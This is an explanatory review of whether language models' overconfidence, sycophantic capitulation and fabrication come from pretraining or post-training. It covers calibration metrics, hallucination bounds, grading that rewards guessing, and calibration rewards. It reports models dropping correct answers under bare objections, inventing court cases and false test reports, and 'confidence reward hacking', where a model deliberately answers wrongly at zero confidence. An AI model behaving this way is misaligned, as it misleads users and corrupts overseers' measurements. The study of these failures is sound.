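# Overconfidence, agreement and fabrication in language models: telling what pretraining passes on from what post-training adds

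## The behaviours, the training stages and the question of origin

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and hold a conversation, which turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. These assistants are known to state wrong answers too confidently, give up right answers when a user objects, and make up facts and sources. All three are forms of overclaiming, which means asserting more than the model's knowledge or evidence supports.

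Researchers disagree about whether a model has these faults as soon as it has learned to predict text or acquires them from the training that makes it an assistant. For agreement with users alone, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that place the origin at three different stages of training. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because researchers use words like "sycophancy" and "inherited" for different things, so the definitions matter more here than usual.

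### Three behaviours

An overconfident model might say that the capital of Australia is Sydney and that it is 95% sure. A model's confidence can also appear in the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, or in its tone, as when it answers without hedging. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) treats token probability, stated confidence and behaviour as separate signals, because one can match the model's accuracy while another does not. A single wrong answer at 95% confidence is little evidence of overconfidence, since one in twenty such answers should be wrong, so overconfidence can only be detected over many answers.

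Sycophantic agreement means adopting a user's stated view or objection without good reason, especially by dropping a correct answer. For example, a model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital, the user replies "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", and the model switches to Sydney. A model should change its answer when the user supplies a sound correction, but this objection offers no argument or alternative answer, so it doesn't justify a change. Yao and colleagues use the same objection in their experiments and call the switch capitulation. They distinguish it from deference, where the user's claim ("I think the answer is B") is in the prompt before the model first answers. Models also change answers for no visible reason, so Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, compare each objection with a neutral remark (the user has been looking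 at the question again this evening) and count only the additional changes that the objection produces.

Fabrication is the production of a specific fact, source or action report that has no basis. The standard example is *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), in which a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had relied on judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. The court listed six of them and ordered the lawyers to write to every judge named as the author of a fake opinion. Judge Castel noted in the sanctions order that the opposing party loses time and money exposing such inventions. A software agent that reports running a test it never ran is also fabricating.

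These behaviours can all appear in one reply, but each also occurs alone. A model can repeat a popular misconception with 95% confidence without inventing anything, invent a citation but hedge about it, or abandon a correct answer in which it had little confidence. The behaviours also interact, which complicates measurement. Yao and colleagues point out that an answer changes only when the user's claim outweighs the lead the model initially gave that answer. They measure both in log-odds of one answer against another, so a claim worth 2 units overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 3. A model that grows more confident during training may therefore change its answer less often even though the user's claim still shifts its log-odds by the same amount.

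### Calibration and its error

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, answers given at that level have probability p of being right. Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right.

The usual summary figure is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

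ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and 60 are right, the answers all fall into one bin. That bin has a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.60, so the calibration error is 0.30.

Because the formula uses absolute values, ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. If the same model gives another 100 answers at 30% confidence and again gets 60 right, it is underconfident on those answers, yet the ECE over all 200 is still 0.30. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) also reports a signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, which is +0.30 for the first batch and −0.30 for the second. The signed gap over both batches is zero, so it can't replace ECE. A model can also have an ECE of zero when its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, for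 example if it gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. ECE also changes with the number of bins, so two studies may report different values only because they binned differently.

### From raw text to product

Pipelines differ between developers, but most now follow roughly the same order. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) released the training data and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models. A checkpoint is a model saved at one point in training, and a lineage is the series of checkpoints that descend from one base model.

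Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which came largely from crawled sources and included academic papers. At each position the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training rewards it for giving more probability to the token that actually follows, without checking whether the text is true.

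Mid-training keeps the same objective but changes the data. Olmo 3 was trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, then, in a shorter stage, on long documents. The mid-training mix deliberately included instruction data, meaning prompts with an assistant's replies, and worked reasoning written by other companies' models. The developers removed the special markers that separate turns in a chat because test models trained on them kept printing them in their answers.

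These stages produce the base model, which is trained only to predict text and has had no post-training. Olmo 3 Base fits that definition, but some of the text it learned to predict was an assistant answering a user. Huang and Cai followed the 7-billion-parameter version through training and saw agreement with users rise sharply when the instruction data was introduced. Whether that rise counts as originating in pretraining depends partly on how the training stages are labelled.

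Post-training covers everything done to the base model to make it an assistant, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The data consist of example prompts paired with the responses the developer wants, and the Instruct version of Olmo 3 used about 2.15 million prompts. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes in its summary of a similar recipe, the model is still trained to predict the next token, so SFT rewards imitating the example responses whether or not they are good. Many of those responses come from other assistants. Ettinger and colleagues replaced older answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) caution that the models that wrote such data had already gone through preference training at another company, and that outsiders cannot trace what that training passed on through the text.

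Preference optimization works on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. Training moves the model towards the better response and away from the worse. Some developers first train a reward model on such pairs to predict which response a judge would prefer, then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Others train on the pairs directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). The judge can be a person or a model, and some pairs are made without one. For many of Olmo 3's pairs, a large model (Qwen3 32B) wrote the preferred response and a much smaller one (Qwen3 0.6B) wrote the rejected response, on the assumption that the larger model does better. For other pairs, a GPT model ranked the responses. In both kinds, the preferred response tended to be longer, so the model would have learned to be wordy. To prevent this, the developers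 capped the length difference at 100 tokens in the conversational data.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model receives a reward when an automatic check finds its answer correct, for instance when its code passes a set of tests. This check is a fixed rule that replaces the reward model. In practice, the stage often includes other kinds of task as well. Olmo 3's included general chat, where no fixed rule can determine whether an answer is correct.

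The developers then choose which checkpoint to release. Ettinger and colleagues based their choice on average benchmark scores, response length and a "vibe test", in which staff tried the model and judged it by feel. After release, the company that runs the product adds standing instructions, an interface and perhaps a search tool, and it may collect users' ratings for the next round of training.

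When developers release a checkpoint for every training stage, outsiders can measure a behaviour before and after each one. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes such a release for another model with the same order of stages, but few developers offer this. Even when they do, a stage may start from a different model's checkpoint. The Instruct version of Olmo 3, for example, began its SFT from the fine-tuned checkpoint of a sister model built for long reasoning.

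### What "inherited" can mean

When a researcher writes that a model inherited a fault from pretraining, the claim can have at least three meanings.

The clearest sign that a behaviour comes from pretraining is that the base model shows it, as Yao and colleagues found for deference to a claim in the prompt.

Another possibility is that the base model already holds the behaviour in a latent form, which later training brings out. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) offer evidence for this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They extracted a direction corresponding to sycophancy from the internal activity of early pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3, and found that adding it to the finished assistant's activity still made the output more sycophantic. In their view, post-training "elicits rather than installs" such traits. That is a reasonable reading, but a direction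 that changes the output when researchers add it may not be one the base model uses on its own.

The remaining meaning of inheritance is that the choice of base model determines how strong the behaviour ends up. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) argue for inheritance in this sense in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, but they study cognitive biases, such as the effect of framing on a decision, not overclaiming.

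Base models can show a behaviour even when the choice between them doesn't affect the result of post-training. Suppose two base models both agree with mistaken users 30% of the time. If one company's instruction data raise both to 60% and another's lower both to 10%, the choice of base model makes no difference. The choice can also matter when neither base model shows much of the behaviour. For example, two models might both start near zero, and identical tuning might take one to 10% and the other to 60%. Huang and Cai add that how much a model yields can be present before post-training, while the pattern of which questions it yields on forms during it.

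In this report, a disposition is a tendency the model has because of what it learned in pretraining, whether it appears immediately or only after later training. An incentive is anything in post-training or deployment that rewards a behaviour, such as preference labels, grading rules, user feedback or release criteria.

### The comparisons that would answer the question

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, ask how a model's behaviour would have changed if the updates from a given training stage had not occurred. Observing the model both with and without that stage would require training twice, so they estimate the difference mathematically from the record of parameter updates. They have tried this method on image classification and toxic text detection. For overclaiming, most of the evidence comes from experiments that vary one part of the training process and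 hold the rest constant.

The most direct test of pretraining is to change it while holding post-training fixed. Ideally, researchers would pretrain the same model on different bodies of text and then tune every copy identically. Itzhak and colleagues dismiss this as too expensive, which is surely true for large models. The affordable alternative is to give two existing base models the same instruction data, but such models usually differ in design and size as well as in pretraining text.

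Researchers can isolate the effects of post-training by comparing models that share a base but were trained differently afterwards. Some public models already allow this. Meta's own Instruct model and the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 both start from the Llama 3.1 base, so any difference between them must come from later training. Comparing successive checkpoints of one model can isolate individual stages, though each stage acts on a model already shaped by the earlier ones. Chance also affects the results, so Itzhak and colleagues repeat their tuning with three random seeds to measure how much. They also vary both the base and the data in a design called cross-tuning, where each of two base models trains on the other's instruction data.

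Finally, one can hold the weights fixed and change the prompt or the product, which can have very large effects. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Ettinger and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct scored 3.3% from memory and 79.2% with a search tool. Smaller changes also matter. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that tuned models put more confidence in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when it comes from the user. Comparing a base model in plain text with its tuned version in a chat format therefore changes both the weights and the prompt format.

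Even perfect experiments might not show what share of a behaviour comes from each training stage. Suppose an assistant agrees with mistaken users 60% of the time, and replacing either the base model or the instruction data alone would reduce that to 10%. Each change removes 50 percentage points, and the two reductions add up to 100, more than the original 60, because the behaviour depends on both the base model and the data. There is then no single answer to how much of the behaviour comes from pretraining, though experiments can still show what changing the base model would do.

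The second question is the practical one. Developers who believe that preference training causes sycophantic agreement penalise that agreement in the reward. If the behaviour was already present before preference training, the penalty is at best a late correction, and Yang and colleagues argue that prevention should begin with the selection of data for pretraining and SFT. They add that attributing the fault to preference training blames the users and raters whose approval the model learned to win, whereas attributing it to SFT data blames the developers who chose the data. Sometimes the fault could lie with different organisations. If Tülu 3 invents a court case, the source may be the Allen Institute's tuning or Meta's base model.

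## Why models guess: next-token prediction and right-or-wrong grading

A base model would produce false statements even if every sentence in its training text were true. Kalai and Vempala proved this for a simplified version of pretraining in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the proof in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and argued that the problem persists after later training because developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they revised the argument for *Nature* and tested part of it on commercial models. These researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, use "hallucination" to mean any plausible false statement, including fabrications and simple mistakes such as miscounting letters.

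### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala assume ideal conditions, in which every training document is true and contains at most one fact, the world doesn't change, and the model generates text without a prompt. Their claim concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 isn't arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers, and there is no statistical reason for it to get such comparisons wrong.

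Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the data. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 200 in 1,000 chance that the other 999 don't give that person's birthday. By the same logic, about 20% of future birthday statements in this kind of text should concern people whose birthdays are not in the training data. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

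A model that predicts such text well must therefore reserve about 20% of its probability for birthdays it hasn't seen. It has no way of telling which date is right for a person it has never read about, so it spreads that probability over all 365 dates, 364 of which are wrong. When developers use the model to generate text, about 20% of its birthday statements come out of this reserve, and nearly all of those are false. In general, with probability of at least 99% and for any learning algorithm, the bound is:

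hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √(number of training documents)

The term with 300 is tiny when possible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, and the term with 7 is tiny when there are many documents. The bound is then roughly the share of facts seen once, minus miscalibration. It also assumes that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. Real life is more predictable, so if many people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and fabricate less.

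The bound uses the number of birthdays seen only once, here 200, only to estimate how many birthdays the data left out. It would still hold if a model memorised all 200, so it does not imply that models forget facts they saw only once.

Miscalibration here concerns the probability with which the model generates a statement, not the confidence it states. For the birthday of a person it has never read about, a base model might give each date a probability of 1/365. Each date is right with that probability, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But if it then samples a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, and the reader will see the date without its probability. The theory therefore predicts that base models fabricate, but not that they are overconfident, which fits the evidence that base models are often well calibrated.

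### From classifying statements to generating them

The later papers derive a more general bound by comparing two tasks: generating valid text and judging whether a given text is valid. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test, called Is-It-Valid, in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are falsehoods chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. One looks up the probability the model gives to a statement and accepts the statement as valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible falsehoods. The bound is:

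generation error rate ≥ 2 × Is-It-Valid error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ, the miscalibration term, is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of real text above it.

The classifier can err by accepting a falsehood or by rejecting a true statement, and each kind of mistake implies about twice as much error in generation. For example, a falsehood that the model rates above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation errors as to the test errors.

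If the true statements that the model rates below the threshold make up 20% of real text, they make up 10% of the test, because only half of the test's statements are true. A calibrated model also puts 20% of its own output below the threshold. True statements can account for very little of that 20%, since there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be false, so a 10% error rate on the test again implies an error rate of nearly 20% in generation.

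All this depends on a small δ, which pretraining tends to produce. If a model gave too much total probability to the outputs above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training usually finds such easy improvements. δ equals the slope of the training loss with respect to this scaling, so it is zero when the loss is at a minimum. A small δ is a weaker condition than a low expected calibration error, because it involves only one threshold.

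The full version of the theorem allows for questions and for training text that includes "I don't know". A birthday question then has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. With N training examples, and again with 99% probability, the bound for arbitrary facts is:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 100 million examples, 20% of them seen once, and perfect calibration, the two middle terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, so the model must give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in this case, so the bound is nearly tight. With only a million examples, the sampling term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum error rate drops to about 8%. These figures assume that users ask about each person as often as the training text does. If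 users ask mainly about obscure people, the model will do worse.

Reading many instances of "I don't know" does not teach a model to say it whenever it lacks a fact, because people who write about someone's birthday often know the date, even if the model has never read about that person. A model that abstained on everyone it had never read about would abstain more often than the text does, which would make it a worse predictor and increase δ. For the same reason, a model that always answered "I don't know" would never err but would predict text very badly.

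Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors would also arise in a system that fitted the distribution of whole documents at once, because any such distribution can be rewritten as a series of next-word predictions. They therefore reject another common explanation, that the statistical cause is generating word by word, which forces a model that has begun "Adam Kalai was born on" to produce some date.

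### What the bound does and doesn't explain

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records sampled from IMDb. Each record gave an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the models' output rose from about 0 to about 50%. A figure that low is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

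Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned language models on short biographies and repeated a small part of the training data, sometimes only 5%. The repetition makes a model put too much probability on the repeated facts and less on inventions. It reduced hallucination significantly in six of eight configurations, by up to 40%, without lowering accuracy. Developers usually remove duplicates from pretraining data, and this result suggests that doing so may increase hallucination. But Miao and Kearns didn't pretrain a large model, so the effect at that scale is uncertain. The paper's listed reviewers, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, appear to be Kalai and Vempala, so it had less outside scrutiny than publication in a journal would suggest.

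For facts that appear often in the training data, the bound falls to zero, so it gives no reason to expect errors. This fits country capitals, which models rarely get wrong. Invented references are harder to explain. They are among the best-known hallucinations, yet few real titles should appear only once, because authors, publishers and indexes all repeat them. Kalai and Vempala accept that their theory doesn't account for these inventions and suggest that models may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else. If so, a model that looks titles up in a database should do better, even if the database holds only what was in the training data.

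Models also misspell words and miscount letters for reasons unrelated to repetition. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K), which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly found one. Models also err on problems that no computer could solve quickly, on questions unlike those in their training data, and on topics where the training text is wrong, such as popular misconceptions.

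Kalai and Vempala give three reasons to expect many facts to appear only once, even in a training set that covers much of the web. Developers delete duplicates, public meeting notes and similar pages are full of details nobody repeats, and in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears once however large the collection grows. These reasons are reasonable, but the researchers don't measure the share. They offer only illustrations, such as that half of all lunch posts or 20% of birthdays might appear once. Without a count from a real pretraining corpus, we can't use the theory to predict how often a particular base model should fabricate.

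Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim than Kalai and his colleagues, arguing in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is mathematically inevitable in any model. Their main proof lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. They add that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so a model that always answers such questions will be wrong about infinitely many of them.

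Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample in which a system uses a table of known answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood. This is compatible with the diagonal proof, which counts any reply other than the true answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". The proof shows that no model can answer everything correctly, not that a model must make things up. Even better models will need to abstain. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, OpenAI notes that some questions are unanswerable regardless of a model's size or its ability to search.

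The bound therefore applies only to models that remain calibrated as predictors of text. Post-training can break that calibration, for example by teaching a model to abstain far more often than people do in writing. If that is possible, there must be another reason why released assistants still make things up.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. Its expected score is p if it answers and 0 if it responds "I don't know". Answering therefore has a higher expected score whenever p is above zero, even if the answer has a 99% chance of being wrong. For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday still gets a higher expected score by naming a date.

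Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. But its rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a partly invented answer.

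Their comparison of two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA shows how much this can matter:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. If a point were deducted for each error, o4-mini would score −56.2 and GPT-5-mini −4.8. o4-mini's higher accuracy did not reflect greater knowledge. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

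A penalty for errors changes the incentive, as some school examinations have long recognised. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain, while at exactly 75% it makes no difference. Setting t to zero removes the penalty and restores ordinary accuracy grading.

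Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when errors are harmless and abstain when they are serious. They tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and added a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary accuracy grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score (GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42), so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point, the safeguard raised every score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than never answering, so stating the penalty was evidently not enough to make them cautious.

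The derivation shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but it doesn't show that benchmark scores shape models. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use these scores to choose data, algorithms and models for release. That is plausible, and the developers of Olmo 3 did consider average benchmark scores when they chose a checkpoint. Still, it would take an experiment to establish how much less a model would fabricate if leaderboards had used another scoring rule.

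### What accuracy rewards do to stated confidence

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, right-or-wrong grading enters training directly, because the score is the reward. Several groups have used this stage to study the confidence that a model states along with its answer. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is the same whether the stated confidence is 99% or 20%. Accuracy-only training therefore encourages guessing but doesn't directly reward raising or lowering the stated confidence.

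The results of Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, fit this fairly well. They took Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and trained it further on mathematics problems with different rewards. They then tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions, mostly factual or reading tasks. Accuracy and ECE are averages, in per cent:

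| Further training | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 34.4 | 45.4 | 46.9 |
| Accuracy-only reward | 64.2 | 31.5 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| Accuracy and calibration reward | 65.3 | 14.5 | 44.0 | 31.2 |
| Fine-tuning on confidence, then the accuracy and calibration reward | 67.2 | 8.6 | 45.7 | 18.2 |

Accuracy-only training reduced the calibration error slightly on mathematics and increased it somewhat elsewhere. Most of the error was there before this training began. But Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training by then, so Wang and colleagues' experiment can't show whether its overconfidence came from pretraining or from earlier post-training.

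In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards on smaller models, mainly the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, the accuracy-only reward left the model more overconfident than the rewards that also scored confidence. This compares models after training, so it doesn't show whether accuracy-only rewards cause overconfidence or merely fail to correct it. The nearly flat figures from Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation, at least for a model that is already overconfident.

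The calibration reward in the table, known as RLCR, gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At a stated confidence of 90%, the amount subtracted is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, stating p maximizes the expected reward, which is then p². Because p² increases with p, a model earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly.

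The RLCR reward can be derived by adding up a model's scores on many examinations that apply the examination penalty with different thresholds t. By stating confidence c, the model commits to answering whenever t is below c. Tan and colleagues prove that any such sum gives a reward under which the model does best by stating its confidence honestly and never gains from deliberate mistakes. If the examinations with threshold t have weight 2(1 − t), the total is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward.

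Small changes to the formula can make a wrong answer score better than an honest attempt. If a developer drops the point for correctness and rewards only calibration, an honest model with a 50% chance of being right loses 0.25 points on average. It would lose nothing by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. The same problem arises if the developer keeps the point for correctness but doubles the calibration penalty. An honest answer with probability p of being right then earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half, so the model scores higher on hard questions by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

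Tan and colleagues observed this in training and call it confidence reward hacking. With calibration as the only reward, Qwen 2.5's accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset. With the doubled penalty, the results depended on the task. In HotpotQA, the model answers questions from source texts, and the researchers used a version with two of the sources removed. Compared with the accuracy-only reward, accuracy on this version fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions, from 43% to 23% on medium ones and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, it fell from between 39% and 53% to practically zero. On BigMath it hardly changed, even though the model solved only about a third of the hard problems. An incentive to give up evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to do so.

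When the calibration penalty was doubled, the model in some cases learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That reply is better for a user than a confident invention, and it is right when the model doesn't know the answer, but the model also gave it for many problems it could have solved. With the ordinary RLCR reward, which doesn't double the penalty, accuracy stayed close to that of accuracy-only training on most tasks.

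Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, keep a reward for correctness for the same reason. Their method trains the model to estimate its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and it is trained to match the share of its attempts that succeed. After reasoning, it estimates how likely the answer it reached is to be right. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced calibration error on a set of mathematics problems by 52.5% relative to the best method that asks for confidence only once, with accuracy within 2.1 points of the best result.

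Reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens only the responses a model produces, so even a well-designed reward gives a model that almost never states 30% confidence little opportunity to learn when 30% would be right. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and Olmo3-7B before any calibration training and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 50%. Most wrong answers also had high stated confidence. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1 points lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

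To fix this, they first fine-tune the model on its own answers, replacing the stated confidence with a better estimate and making low and high values equally common. This roughly halved the remaining error on mathematics (last row of the table). The confidence a model expresses after reinforcement learning therefore depends heavily on its earlier training.

These experiments test the grading argument only indirectly, because they measure the confidence score that accompanies an answer. The argument is about whether a model answers or abstains, so measuring how fabrication changes after reinforcement learning is a more direct test.

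### Two causes of the same error

Kalai and colleagues name two causes of false statements but do not estimate how much each contributes, and their SimpleQA data suggest that doing so would be difficult. When they told GPT-5-mini to guess, its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7% of all questions, with no change to its weights. The gaps in the model's knowledge came from its training, but the instructions largely determined whether it gave a false answer when it didn't know. An error of this kind requires both a gap in knowledge and a reason to answer anyway, so neither cause has a fixed share.

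Researchers could measure how each cause affects the error rate by pretraining models on text with different shares of facts that appear only once, then training each model under several different penalties for errors. So far they have studied the two causes separately. Miao and Kearns varied how often facts appear, but only in very simple or fine-tuned models, while Tan and colleagues varied the reward for models that had already been pretrained.

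## How to test a base model and its tuned descendants on equal terms

Most of the evidence about where overclaiming originates comes from comparing a base model with the assistants built from it. Asking both models the same questions and counting their faults can mislead, because a base model treats a question as text to continue. After "What is the capital of Australia?" it may answer, but it may also add four more quiz questions or carry on in the style of a travel guide. If it agrees with fewer mistaken users than the assistant does, that may be because it wasn't replying to them.

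### Getting both models to answer

A base model's results depend heavily on the template, the fixed text placed around a question, such as labels for the user and the assistant. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template, whereas the Qwen2.5 models answered every question even without one. Templates also changed accuracy. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the same weights each time, solved 69.0% given the bare question, 61.6% after four worked examples, 50.6% in Qwen's template and none in the template that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero.

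The simplest remedy is to give both models the same plain-text prompt, with a few solved examples before the question. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes such a test, in which models had to list the acceptable answers to a question. With the same three examples, the base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.384 and 0.382, but the Instruct version scored 0.417 in its own chat template. A researcher who ran each model in its usual format would have credited instruction tuning with a gain that appeared only with the template.

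However, solved examples show a model a style of answer as well as a format. If all three examples give a short, confident answer, both models will probably do the same, which may erase the difference in overconfidence that the study was meant to measure. The prompt is also unlike anything the assistant's users would write.

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead used the Instruct model's tokenizer to prepare prompts for both the base and Instruct models, so the inputs were byte-identical and only the weights differed. This puts the base model at a disadvantage if it has rarely seen the markers that separate turns in a chat.

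Since no format is neutral, running every model in both plain text and the chat template is safer. Yao and colleagues did this with 13 checkpoints. For most base models, the chat template changed the median lead of the chosen answer by less than half a unit of log-odds, though Llama 3.1's changed by as much as 1.3. Some tuned models were more sensitive. Mistral Instruct's lead was between 5 and 8 in plain text and between 14 and 16 in chat, so much of its firmness depended on the format. Llama 3.1 Instruct was about equally firm in both, so its firmness comes from the weights. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same check to confident factual errors and found that the template accounted for part, but far from all, of the increase after tuning.

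Running both formats doubles the work, and some combinations fail. In the chat format, the base version of OLMo 2 stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, so Yao and colleagues excluded it from their conversational results. Small changes to a prompt can also reverse a result. With plain-text prompts, OLMo 2 base deferred more to the user than to a professor, but it deferred more to the professor after Yao and colleagues added the labels "User" and "Assistant" to those prompts.

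### Answers that drop out of the comparison

Even with a good prompt, base models produce many incoherent responses. Yang and colleagues asked models for personal advice and had GPT-4o judge whether each response emotionally validated the user. The base version of Olmo 3 did so in 26.4% of its responses. Only 36% of its responses were coherent, and among those the rate was 47.1%. The SFT checkpoint's rate rose only from 83.9% to 84.1% when incoherent responses were excluded, because nearly all its responses were coherent. Excluding incoherent responses therefore reduced the apparent effect of SFT from 57.5 percentage points to 37.0.

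Both figures for the base model are flawed. In the unfiltered one, rambling counts as independence from the user. The filtered one covers about a third of the questions, perhaps the easiest to answer coherently, but is compared with an SFT figure that covers nearly all of them. A study should at least report both, as Yang and colleagues do.

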